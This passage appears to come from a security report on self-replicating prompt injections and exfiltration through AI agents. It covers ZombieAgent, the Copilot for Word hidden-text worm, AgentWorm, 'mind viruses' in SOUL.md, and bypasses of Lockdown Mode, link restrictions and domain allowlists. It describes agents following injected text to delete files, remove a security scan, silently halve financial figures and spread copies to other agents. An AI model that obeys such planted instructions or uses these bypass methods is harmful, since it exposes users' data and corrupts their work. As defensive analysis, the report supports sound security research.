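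In the town, however, the infection's spread depended on memory. Each agent stored memories and loaded only three at a time, chosen partly by how important the model judged them. GPT-4o rated the injection 1.94 out of 10, so agents loaded other memories instead and the infection died out after about three turns. The researchers then added a line telling any model that rated memories to give this one the top score. GPT-4o rated it 10 every time, and only this version infected whole towns.

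Labelling messages from other agents reduced the success rate by only 5% on its own. Adding a special symbol to mark text that did not come from the user stopped every attack the researchers tried when used together with labelling. They wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, using 14 kinds on a system of six agents. Four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but these figures include injections that do not replicate.

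### ZombieAgent

*ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes several attacks that Zvika Babo developed against ChatGPT when a user had connected it to Gmail or a similar service. Babo reported the attacks to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

ChatGPT had all three properties. It could read the user's mailbox, anyone could send an email to that mailbox, and it could open web addresses. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which ChatGPT read when the user next asked it to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT then sent private data out through OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer.

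OpenAI had already tried to block this method by preventing ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. Babo got around the restriction by supplying a complete address for every letter and digit, much as Ayush Paul later did against Claude. To keep the characters in order, Babo prepared a separate set of addresses for each position, so a string of 20 letters and digits would need 720 addresses.

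To spread the attack, the email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect email addresses from the inbox and send them out in the same way. The attacker's server then emailed the same instructions to each address. These were probably good targets, because people who have recently written to an employee are likely to include colleagues, whose own assistants may have access to the same company's data. Radware notes that this method would let an attacker target a particular organisation.

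In the ZombieAgent attack, ChatGPT leaked the email addresses, and the attacker's server copied the injection and sent it to them. Radware (2026) calls this "Autonomous Propagation" in its announcement, but SecurityWeek also says the attacker sends the new emails. By this report's definition, ZombieAgent is not a self-replicating injection, because the agent does not write the copy.

An agent without shared write access can therefore still help an attack spread if the attacker sends the copies. The lethal trifecta was enough here. Private data is optional for a self-replicating injection, but this attack needed it because the addresses were in it. The attacker can send a perfect copy every time and improve the text as the attack goes on. Unlike Morris II, however, the attack stops spreading if a defender blocks the attacker's server or emails. The emails also come from a stranger rather than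 a colleague's account.

A separate attack, which established persistence, began when the user shared a poisoned file with ChatGPT. The file made ChatGPT save two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

To prevent attacks like this, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connected service, and from opening an attacker's web address that came from memory. But Babo found that ChatGPT could read its memory first and the mailbox afterwards. The rule in memory pointed to an email that contained the web address, so the rule itself did not need to contain one.

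Radware's timeline lists a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack, but not the number of attempts. It includes no figure for people infected through someone else's inbox. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can steal data from a real product and has a way to find the next victims, but not that it can spread from agent to agent.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

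On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The company had found the injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against the kind of attacks GPT-Red writes. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI gave the attacking model the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere public. The training tasks involved tools such as email and calendars.

OpenAI's main examples cover three channels:

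| Channel | Where the agent met the injection | What it did for the attacker | Where it put the copy | Model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A message about a training session | Replied in Spanish | The reply | A research model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Files | A fake system warning in a dataset | Deleted a folder of reports | A file | A research model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Slack | A trail of messages | Sent tokens of recognition to chosen colleagues | A new message | GPT-5.5 |

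In the email example, the user told the assistant to answer the fitness message and book a session for Thursday afternoon. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and to quote its full text, with the routine administrative reason that a scheduling system would index it. Replying in Spanish is harmless, but it shows that the injection can carry a second instruction along with the request to copy the message.

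Unlike Morris II, this attack needs no elaborate jailbreak and does not rely on a search to retrieve the injection. The user has asked the assistant to answer the email that contains it. A filter that looks for similarities between incoming and outgoing text might flag the reply, but it might also flag many legitimate ones.

The file example was more destructive. The user had asked the agent to make an Excel workbook from a dataset without asking any questions. The dataset contained what looked like a system warning, and the agent deleted the user's reports and then copied the whole attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a related case in which the injection imitated the notes that agent software writes to summarise a long session. It caused the agent to remove a security scan from a build script, a file that tells a computer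 how to assemble a program. Some injections also spread through comments in code, according to *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (2026), from the Russian site SecurityLab.

The Slack attack gradually drew the agent away from the user's task. The first message asked the agent only to read something else, which was allowed, and that led to further instructions. Each step looked related to the one before, and the agent finally sent the tokens and reposted the injection. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, devised this attack, while a smaller model based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks.

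In the Slack attack, which accounts call "multi-hop", the hops were between messages that one agent read, not between agents. Cross points out that each of OpenAI's published examples ends once one agent has reproduced the injection. OpenAI rewarded its attacking model for getting a copy into a public channel, not for getting a second agent to follow it.

The second step may be harder than the first, and the examples do not show how often it would succeed. They also do not require the full trifecta. All three agents read untrusted content and wrote somewhere that another agent might read. The email and Slack agents could also send information to other people, but stealing private data was not the aim. The agent that deleted the reports did not need to contact anyone outside.

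OpenAI's agents used only simulated tools in these examples. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals, so that future models' training will include such injections.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Large numbers of agents with different owners read each other's text there, a situation the laboratory experiments had to simulate. Many of the agents were OpenClaw assistants. Owners signed up an assistant by giving it a skill file with instructions to visit the site regularly, read posts and write its own. Willison noted at the time that the file also required agents to fetch new instructions from the site every four hours and follow them.

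An assistant with access to its owner's files or email had all three properties as soon as it joined. Strangers' posts were untrusted content, and a public post could carry private data to anyone. Being able to post also gave the assistant write access to a shared space. The risk was greater because agents read new posts on a schedule, even if their owners had asked for nothing. An injection could in principle have contained instructions for each agent to publish a secret and repeat the injection in its own post.

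A central attack, without replication, was also possible. Anyone who controlled the file of instructions could have reached every agent that fetched it. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had exposed the agents' login keys and let outsiders change existing posts. An attacker could have used that access to put an injection into posts that agents were already reading. Wiz told Moltbook about the flaw, and Moltbook fixed it.

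Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found hidden prompt injections in 506 posts, or 2.6% of those they sampled. This is good evidence that people attempted injections, but it does not show how many agents obeyed them or whether any agent passed one on.

Similar posts by many accounts would not prove that an injection had spread from agent to agent either. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and people could post directly while posing as an agent. One person with a simple program could therefore have produced what looked like an outbreak. To confirm that the injection had spread, an investigator would need the agents' own logs, showing that one agent read the injection and reposted it, and that a second agent read that copy and did the same.

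## Replication through shared documents and memory files

On Moltbook, nobody could tell from the posts alone whether one agent had passed an injection to another. The evidence is easier to find in a shared document because the copied instructions stay in the file. Håkon Måløy's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents. In the attack, Copilot copies hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, and the instructions spread when people share the new file.

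### From one Word document to the next

Måløy's example begins with an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site. The attack then takes five steps:

1. The analysis contains instructions in white, eight-point type on a white background.
2. The employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report and includes the analysis as a source. Word removes colour and font size before it sends the text to the model, so the model reads the hidden instructions along with everything else.
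3. Copilot treats the instructions as part of the employee's request and halves every financial figure in the report.
4. Copilot copies the instructions into the report, again in small white type, and mentions neither change.
5. A colleague uses the report as a source for another document, and Copilot reads the instructions again.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) explains that the injected text presented the copying as source tracking and the white type as a readability aid. If a later report reuses a halved figure, a second halving leaves a quarter of the true value.

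Copilot can find the malicious file without the employee choosing it, using Work IQ, a component that searches the user's own material. In one test, it found the market analysis in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, outside the folder with the other sources, and used it for a quarterly report. The file still had to seem relevant to the request, as the EchoLeak email did.

Måløy then removed the original file, attached only the infected first-quarter report, and asked Copilot for a second-quarter draft. Copilot halved the new figures and added the instructions again. OpenAI's published examples stop once one agent has reproduced the injection, whereas this test includes a second session that reads the copy and follows its instructions. The test covers two generations of documents, which shows that the cycle can continue but not how often it would.

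The attack spreads without private data or a channel back to the attacker. In this example, Copilot could read the company's figures, but the injection only changed them in place. To copy itself, the injection needed Copilot to read an outsider's text and write a document that another Copilot session would read. This would have worked equally well in a report containing nothing confidential. The attacker does not need to hear from the victim, or even know who the victim is, because the harm occurs when someone inside the company believes a false figure.

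This attack spreads only when a person starts another draft or edit with the infected file among its sources, so it is slower than an email worm. In the formula for R, *c* × *r* becomes the number of later Copilot drafts that draw on each infected file. The chain ends if nobody reuses an infected report, but an infected template for monthly reports could start dozens of new chains.

The damage is difficult to trace because the original file is absent from the second session. Someone investigating the second-quarter report finds only a colleague's document among its sources. According to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, Måløy proposes that generated documents include a record of their sources and the changes the model made. This would help investigators trace an infection but would not prevent one.

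Willison (2026) had often seen hidden white text, for instance in job applications, but never any designed to copy itself. Måløy acknowledges Morris II as a predecessor and calls his attack one of the first such attacks publicly demonstrated in the ordinary document workflows of a mainstream office suite.

### Microsoft's response

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The company has since tried two fixes:

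| Date | Microsoft's change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | A new editing mode, Edit with Copilot | It stopped the original wording, but by 9 April Måløy had succeeded with a different injection |
| 14 July | An upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 | On 15 July the full chain worked with modified instructions on GPT-5.6, a newer model |

The second failure is more informative because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6's generation of models against GPT-Red, yet a single researcher, Måløy, got a self-copying injection past GPT-5.6 within a day of the upgrade. Måløy had already been working on the problem for months, and published success rates do not reflect that kind of preparation.

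The attack still worked when he disclosed it, 144 days after his report. He withheld the exact text. Telepolis reported that Microsoft was preparing another fix, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the company had blocked the whole class of attack. In July The Hacker News found no Microsoft advisory on it and no entry in the public vulnerability databases.

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, to review attachments before Copilot uses them, and to check Copilot's documents before sharing them. Distrusting outside documents helps only at the first step, because every later carrier is a colleague's file. The other two precautions require someone to look for white text, for instance by changing the colour of the whole document. He doubts that a filter can solve the problem, because a model has to process a text to judge it, and the text can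 influence the judgement.

In the meantime, Microsoft patched three other Copilot flaws that allowed data theft, together called ReLeak, between September and November. The team behind EchoLeak published them on 3 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

In the ReLeak attack, an email made Copilot create a file with private information in a web address, and Microsoft's own background software then opened the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A drafting assistant may therefore be able to communicate externally through the files it writes, even if nobody sends them. ReLeak and Måløy's attack both used the ability to write a document, although ReLeak did not copy itself and Måløy's attack did not steal data.

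### Files that an agent loads at every start

An infected report has an effect only when someone uses it as a source, but an instruction in a file that the agent loads every time it starts can affect every session. iTnews reports that in June Måløy disclosed a related weakness in Copilot's memory, in which a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save an unwanted memory. That memory affected later sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed that flaw for all customers.

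OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in ordinary text files. SOUL.md describes the assistant's personality and values, and AGENTS.md holds its working rules. At the start of each session, the software adds both to the system prompt, the instructions that precede everything else the model reads. The agent can edit both files, and the software does not check who last changed them.

AgentWorm, which its authors first called ClawWorm when they released it in March 2026, uses AGENTS.md in three phases:

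1. **Persistence.** An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to add two entries to its AGENTS.md file. One is a task to perform at startup. The other is a rule to post the injection whenever someone sends a message or a tool result appears in the chat.
2. **Execution.** The software loads the file at the next start, and the agent performs the task. Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks: collecting details about the computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching new orders from the attacker's web address.
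3. **Propagation.** The agent follows the posting rule, and other agents in the chat read the result.

The attack edits the victim's AGENTS.md, which makes the injection persist but does not spread it, because no other agent reads that file. The injection spreads through the post in the group chat, where agents share write access.

Zhang and colleagues compared three routes from one agent to the next. They tested each route with the three tasks and five models, running each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the new victim saved the injection, performed the task after a restart, and later included the injection in a reply to a routine request. In a separate test, they followed 30 chains of infection per route for up to five hops.

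| Route | What the infected agent posts | Successful infections | Average length of a chain, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A link to the attacker's page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Skill | A recommendation to install the attacker's skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct text | The full instructions | 55% | 3.0 |

The overall success rate was 63%. Direct text succeeded slightly more often than the web page in a single infection but did not spread as far. Each model rewrote the text, so an order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer. A link or skill name is short enough to survive unchanged. Many of the web and skill chains reached the five-hop limit, so the test does not show how far they could have gone.

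The researchers used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, unless they stated otherwise, and they appear to have used it for the chains too. Minimax accepted direct text in 96% of single infections. The message therefore weakened over several hops even with the model that was easiest to attack.

Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax. The infected agent could argue for up to eight turns and start again twice. These retries raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78%.

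Kimi's results also show that an agent can spread an injection without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi saved the injection in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but performed the task in 48%. A security product that looks for harmful commands would miss an agent that refuses the command but still passes on the injection.

Success appears to have varied with the task in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the choice of task made no difference. The average success rate was 69% for collecting details about the computer and 57% for fetching new orders. With GLM-5 and direct text, the gap was much wider, at 62% and 16%.

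They also estimate how an outbreak would grow if every infected agent reached five others in each round. The reproduction number, R, would be five times the attack's success rate, or between 2.0 and 4.2. Their model predicts that 37 to 58% of agents would stay infected even if owners cleaned half of them every round. But it assumes that a cleaned agent can be infected again at once and that nobody blocks the attack at its source. The web route depends on a page that a hosting company could remove, and the skill route depends on a skill that a marketplace could remove.

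### SOUL.md and the "mind viruses"

AgentWorm's text is a technical setup procedure. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would also pass on an idea or goal because another agent had persuaded them to adopt it. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and EPFL, call such an idea a mind virus. They started with simple candidates, had a language model rewrite them, and kept the versions that spread best.

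The researchers first tested a team of six coding agents that shared a project, a task list and a set of files. They infected one agent through its system prompt and allowed it only to send messages. After 30 turns, another model graded each agent's notes for signs that it had adopted the idea, and only the highest grade counted as an infection.

A harmless devotion to whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents wrote scripts to add its slogans to every file, and some discussed "purging" colleagues who had not converted. Few agents adopted either kind of idea when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who had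 to persuade the rest.

The second setting tested transmission over longer chains of agents. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all record of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The researchers modelled this setup on OpenClaw, with a SOUL.md file that the software loaded into the system prompt. They ran several meetings at once, and infected agents went on to meet new agents.

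Here Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four instructions to act: write a cryptocurrency advertisement in a file, secretly alter the user's code submissions, delete the user's files, and run an installation script from an unknown source. Where an infected agent had saved the instruction made a large difference to the next meeting:

| Where the agent kept the instruction | Share of attempts | Infected the next agent | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
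|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the instruction in SOUL.md read it as soon as they started. Agents that had saved it in another file often missed or dismissed it and never mentioned it to anyone. For an injection to spread to a growing number of agents, each infected agent would need to meet about two others if the injection was in SOUL.md, or about six if it was in another file.

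The agents chose where to save the instruction, so those that used another file may also have been less convinced by it, which could account for part of the difference. But 68% of their attempts failed because the infected agent did not pass the instruction on, which is consistent with the explanation that the agent had missed or dismissed the file's contents.

Xakep reports that in the 20-step chains, which all four instructions survived, only SOUL.md carried over from one step to the next. Each step consists of several parallel meetings, so an instruction survives if at least one line of infection lasts. A single unbranched line with a 55% chance of continuing at every step would reach the twentieth only about once in 150,000 attempts. Branching makes long chains possible, but a real network would provide it only if infected agents met enough others.

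Agents copied ideas less faithfully than instructions to act. In one chain, a message about American dominance became an argument about the importance of x86 and Linux, the technology the agents ran on. The infection rate stayed about the same while the original idea disappeared. The search for better versions eventually produced texts that told each agent to copy them word for word.

The researchers tried to develop an instruction that would both steal secrets and spread. The attempt had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku passed along all four of the other instructions, including the one to delete the user's files. One failed search doesn't prove that instructions to steal are harder to spread, but an attacker who wants both theft and replication has to find text that makes the model do both.

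### One paragraph of warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to SOUL.md warning of "mind viruses", described as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. Infection almost stopped. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction from its own file.

The researchers tried to get around the warning by developing new versions on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Xakep, they tried more than 150 variants over 15 rounds, and none infected more than one agent in a chain.

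A standing instruction did much less in the "Silent Egress" experiments, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Both the models and the attacks differed. A mind virus contains explicit requests to adopt a protocol and recruit others, so a warning can describe exactly what the agent will see. OpenAI's fitness email contained only a request for a reply that quoted the message, which an agent might not connect with the warning. Nasr and colleagues also broke twelve defences using stronger searches than this one. The warning paragraph is easy to add, but 150 failed variants are weak grounds for relying on it alone.

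Resistance also depended on the model and what the agent was doing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the instruction from its own SOUL.md and warned the next agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain. Agents with an empty SOUL.md and no work to do were the easiest to infect, while those with coding tasks often focused on the project and did not pass the instruction on.

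### Whether reading is more dangerous than writing

In both AgentWorm and the mind virus chain, an agent writes the attacker's text into a file and reads it again later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, released in May 2026, argues that the reading can be more dangerous than the writing. In ordinary computer security, an unauthorised write can corrupt a system, while an unauthorised read mainly threatens secrecy. But a language model chooses its next action based on what it has read, so reading an attacker's text can corrupt an agent's decision-making.

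The paper expresses this as an order of events:

W(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ R(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ A(*t*₃)

Under this account, a file that the agent can both read and write is harmless until three events happen in order. First, the agent writes attacker-influenced text to the file. Later, the software loads the file's contents into the model's context. The agent then takes a high-risk action, such as changing its configuration or messaging another agent.

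The researchers wrote a program to trace the source code of three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. It found 31 files or stored records that an agent could change and the software would later show to the model. Twenty-six of these entered the model's input as if they were part of the user's request, and five entered the system prompt. The researchers then carried an injection over three hops between different frameworks without adapting it to each one.

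*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* found that agents obeyed text more often when it arrived in the user's request than in the system prompt, though it describes the two levels only as "high" and "lower". This finding is compatible with the success of SOUL.md, which is part of the system prompt, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared SOUL.md with files that the agent had to open itself, whereas *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* compared two places where the software loads text. Together, the results suggest that automatic loading helps an attacker a great deal and that loading text as a user request may help more.

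The claim about reading is compatible with the idea of a fourth ingredient, since an injection still cannot reach a second agent unless the first writes something the second will read. The paper refines that idea by adding that the write matters only because an agent later reads it, and that the read matters only because of what that agent can do afterwards. Anyone checking for shared write access should therefore list who can write to each location, which agents read it, and what those agents can do.

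The sequence needs both reading and writing, and the paper includes no measurement that ranks their danger, so calling reading more dangerous is partly a matter of emphasis.

Its defence, RTW-A, interrupts the sequence in four ways:

- **Re-reading.** The software does not show the model a file that has received attacker-influenced text until something has validated the contents.
- **Startup files.** The agent cannot change configuration files that load automatically.
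- **Memory.** Only entries in a fixed format can enter trusted memory, which keeps out free-form summaries that might contain instructions.
- **Permissions.** After an agent has read outside material, the software restricts its high-risk actions.

The researchers prove that if these rules hold, no injection can complete the sequence through any series of agents or files. They also report that the defence stopped every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. The proof depends on labels staying attached to the attacker's text through every copy and summary. In the Word attack, Copilot would have to label the first-quarter report as partly derived from an outside document, and the colleague's Copilot would have to respect that label. Måløy's proposed record of sources would supply some of that information, but nothing currently requires the next agent to use it.

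The restriction on re-reading also covers only attacks that pass through stored text. It doesn't apply when an agent reads a message and forwards it in the same session, because the agent never reloads a file. The limit on permissions would stop that attack only if the software treated sending a message as high-risk.

### The server's part in copying

AgentWorm's web route keeps the attacker's text intact by leaving it on a web page. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, released in September 2026, relies more on an outside server, which inserts a fresh copy of the injection into each document the assistants write. One could object that the server, rather than the assistants, is replicating the injection. In Radware's ZombieAgent attack, the agent did not copy the injection, because the attacker's server wrote and sent the new emails.

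The paper's answer is that the assistant writes three things into the new document from memory before it contacts the server: the goal, an instruction to remember it, and the command for contacting the server. The server expands and tidies this draft, and the assistant then reads the result and compares it with its memory. If the assistant has forgotten the attack, the server has no draft to complete.

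That answer is largely convincing. The agent decides whether the chain continues and puts the copy into the file that the next person receives, which requires shared write access. ChatGPT did neither in the ZombieAgent attack. But the server solves the problem of accurate copying, the third of the four conditions for replication. Without the server, assistants summarised or dropped parts of the injection, and the attack weakened at each hop.

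The version with a server also needs external communication, because the assistant must be able to send a whole document to an outside address. The paper says this is not an exfiltration attack, because the assistant gets the document back, but the server has received the contents and could keep them. If the document is confidential, the assistant has all three parts of the trifecta as well as shared write access. Like the Word attack, the version without a server needs only untrusted content and a place to write.

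*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that outbound access is a realistic assumption. OpenClaw enables its web-fetching tool by default and blocks only private and internal addresses. A strict list of approved addresses would cut the assistants off from the server, so they would have to copy the injection from memory.

The researchers created 36 simulated settings, from healthcare administration to social gatherings, with 3 to 12 people in each. An AI agent, guided by humans, refined the wording of the attack in 12 of them. The researchers then kept the wording unchanged and tested it with new goals in settings not used to refine it. In larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and travelled up to eight hops.

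In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections had succeeded against Luna only 2.94% of the time. The two results measure different things, because the spreading attack had many opportunities to reach each assistant and used wording the researchers had tuned to that model. Still, the difference shows why a published success rate is a poor estimate of *s* in the formula for R.

### Laboratory conditions and real use

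All five attacks used at least some real components, but the researchers arranged much of what happened around them:

| Work | Real components | What the researchers arranged | Longest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Måløy's Word attack | The commercial product | The documents and the requests | Two generations |
| AgentWorm | Unmodified OpenClaw | The chat channel, the first infection and the installed skills | Five hops, the limit |
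| *Mind Viruses* | Commercial and open-weight models | The agent software and every meeting | 20 steps |
| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Three open-source frameworks | The test network | Three hops |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | OpenClaw and commercial models | The people, their files and their tasks | Eight hops |

Several of these arrangements helped the attacker. Zhang and colleagues installed the skill packages in advance, so their 82% does not account for the chance that the marketplace's malware scan would have rejected the skill. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its wording separately for each model. Real groups of agents run on a mixture of models, and a text that spreads on one may stop spreading when it reaches another, as the mind viruses did with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

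In other respects the tests may closely resemble real use. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped AgentWorm completely. They also examined public configurations, and none of the deployments they observed had turned on the controls that would break the cycle.

Public posts proved harder to exploit than direct messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, and the method that had produced mind viruses elsewhere failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, other posts competed for their attention, and their reposts diluted the instruction. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, after adding a conventional script that overwrote the victim's SOUL.md. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites another study of poisoned skill files in which an attack through social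 posts also failed to reach a second hop.

Evidence from Moltbook is consistent with this. The mind virus researchers searched an archive of the site and, as Xakep reports, identified about 2,000 suspected attempts to spread such instructions, by about 400 authors. They found no case in which one had passed from agent to agent. A search of posts could miss an infection that stayed in private files, but with that many attempts, a large outbreak would probably have left visible traces.

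Attackers already plant instructions in memory. Microsoft observed numerous real attempts to bias AI assistants' later advice by making them remember a recommendation, using links that fill in a prompt when someone clicks them. Like AgentWorm, these attempts relied on the planted text persisting, but the text did not copy itself.

One reason may be that attackers often don't need replication. An attacker who controls one agent may already have the computer and the data, and developing a text that spreads takes considerable work. Replication is more useful when outsiders can reach only a few agents and the valuable permissions belong to others deeper in the organisation, which is why Papadopoulos and colleagues chose a coding team for their first test.

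## How each property can be removed, and what is lost

Removing any one of the three properties stops outsiders from stealing data through an agent, even if the model still obeys injected instructions. Removing shared write access stops the agent from spreading an injection. But each removal makes the agent less useful, and attackers have found gaps in most of the barriers. Willison considers external communication by far the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making an agent much less useful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built barriers to it.

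### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the ways data can leave a conversation. It has nothing to do with the GitHub setting of the same name. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the main changes:

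| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | Current information, and pages OpenAI has not stored |
| Images | ChatGPT may not fetch images from the web or show them in ordinary answers | Illustrated answers, though image generation still works |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Long research tasks, and tasks that ChatGPT carries out on websites |
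| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Code that ChatGPT writes there cannot use the network | Small programs that need live data |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Convenience, since the user can still upload them by hand |

A request for a stored page never leaves OpenAI's network, so if an injection gets ChatGPT to put private data in a web address, the attacker's server receives nothing. Because ordinary software enforces this limit, an attacker cannot get around it by persuading the model. Willison praises the setting for that reason, but he also points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

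Lockdown Mode leaves the other two properties in place. ChatGPT keeps its memory and can read uploaded files, and an injection in a file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, and a user can switch the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that it will stop all data from escaping.

In 2026 the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's web page preview could be used to send a conversation to an attacker. The preview displays a page whose code appears in the conversation, and runs it in a sandbox meant to keep that code away from the app's data and the network. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-up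 windows and exempted them from its restrictions. Check Point's page created another frame inside itself, which had its own copy of the pop-up function. ChatGPT did not intercept that copy, so the page could use it to open a window that sent out the conversation.

The attacker could deliver the page through a prompt the user copied, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. In the desktop app, the theft needed no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. Lockdown Mode had restricted the model's tools, but the data left through a display feature, as in the many attacks that used images.

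### Addresses the agent did not compose

Anthropic tried to keep live browsing and restrict the addresses instead. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user has provided or that came from earlier search or fetch results, and software outside the model checks each one. If an injection tells Claude to add the user's private data to an address and open it, the request fails because that exact address has not appeared before.

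Ayush Paul exploited the exception for fetched pages in 2026. According to Willison (2026), Paul claimed on his site that an AI assistant had to identify its user before continuing, and that the limits on Claude's fetching tool meant it had to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd.

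Claude followed the rule throughout, but choosing one link out of 26 on Paul's pages still reveals a letter of the user's private data. The rule is based on the assumption that an address Claude did not write cannot contain that data, which is true of each link on its own.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links in pages it has fetched. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the flaw itself. The fix also limits what ordinary users can do. For example, Claude can read the contents page of an online manual but cannot go from there to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter's address or the user pastes it in.

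Developers who build their own applications on the tool can also limit the number of requests. With a limit of five, an attacker who has 26 links, one for each letter, could extract at most five letters. A page with 1,000 links would roughly double the information leaked, since each choice would convey about 10 bits instead of 4.7. Willison noticed another weakness when the tool came out in September 2025. Many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into the user's message, and the tool then treats any address in that text as one the user provided. An attacker's email could therefore supply a link for every letter.

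*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a related rule that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT's normal mode. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. As a result, ChatGPT can't automatically open links that are meant to be private, such as an invitation to a shared document, because a public crawler should never find them.

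The letter trick still partly works under this rule. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on the blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 pages in the index, enough for every letter and digit. The injection only has to specify which page stands for which character. Rehberger first described the idea in 2023, and OpenAI's paper acknowledges it.

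Rehberger suggests that the agent should not visit the same address twice in a session. That would stop the simplest version of the attack, because most words and keys repeat a character. But an attacker could get around it with a separate set of indexed pages for each position in the stolen text. This takes many more pages, though a large site could have enough.

### Why lists of approved domains leak

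A company can also let the agent contact only domains on an approved list. Such a list stopped every leak in one "Silent Egress" test, where the attacker's server was clearly not on it. But a domain name identifies the service that receives a request, not the people who can read it there. EchoLeak passed through an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests elsewhere. In the cases below, the approved destination itself let the attacker read the data:

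| Product | Approved destination | How an attacker could read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's Agentforce | An old domain for images | The registration had expired, so researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity | A public site that logs web requests | Anyone can open a log there and read what arrives |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own servers | The agent uploaded files with the attacker's account key |
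| ChatGPT | Microsoft's cloud storage | Anyone can rent storage and log the requests for an image |
| Codex | Microsoft's cloud servers | Anyone can rent a server |

The last two come from research that Rehberger published in August 2025, which Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises.

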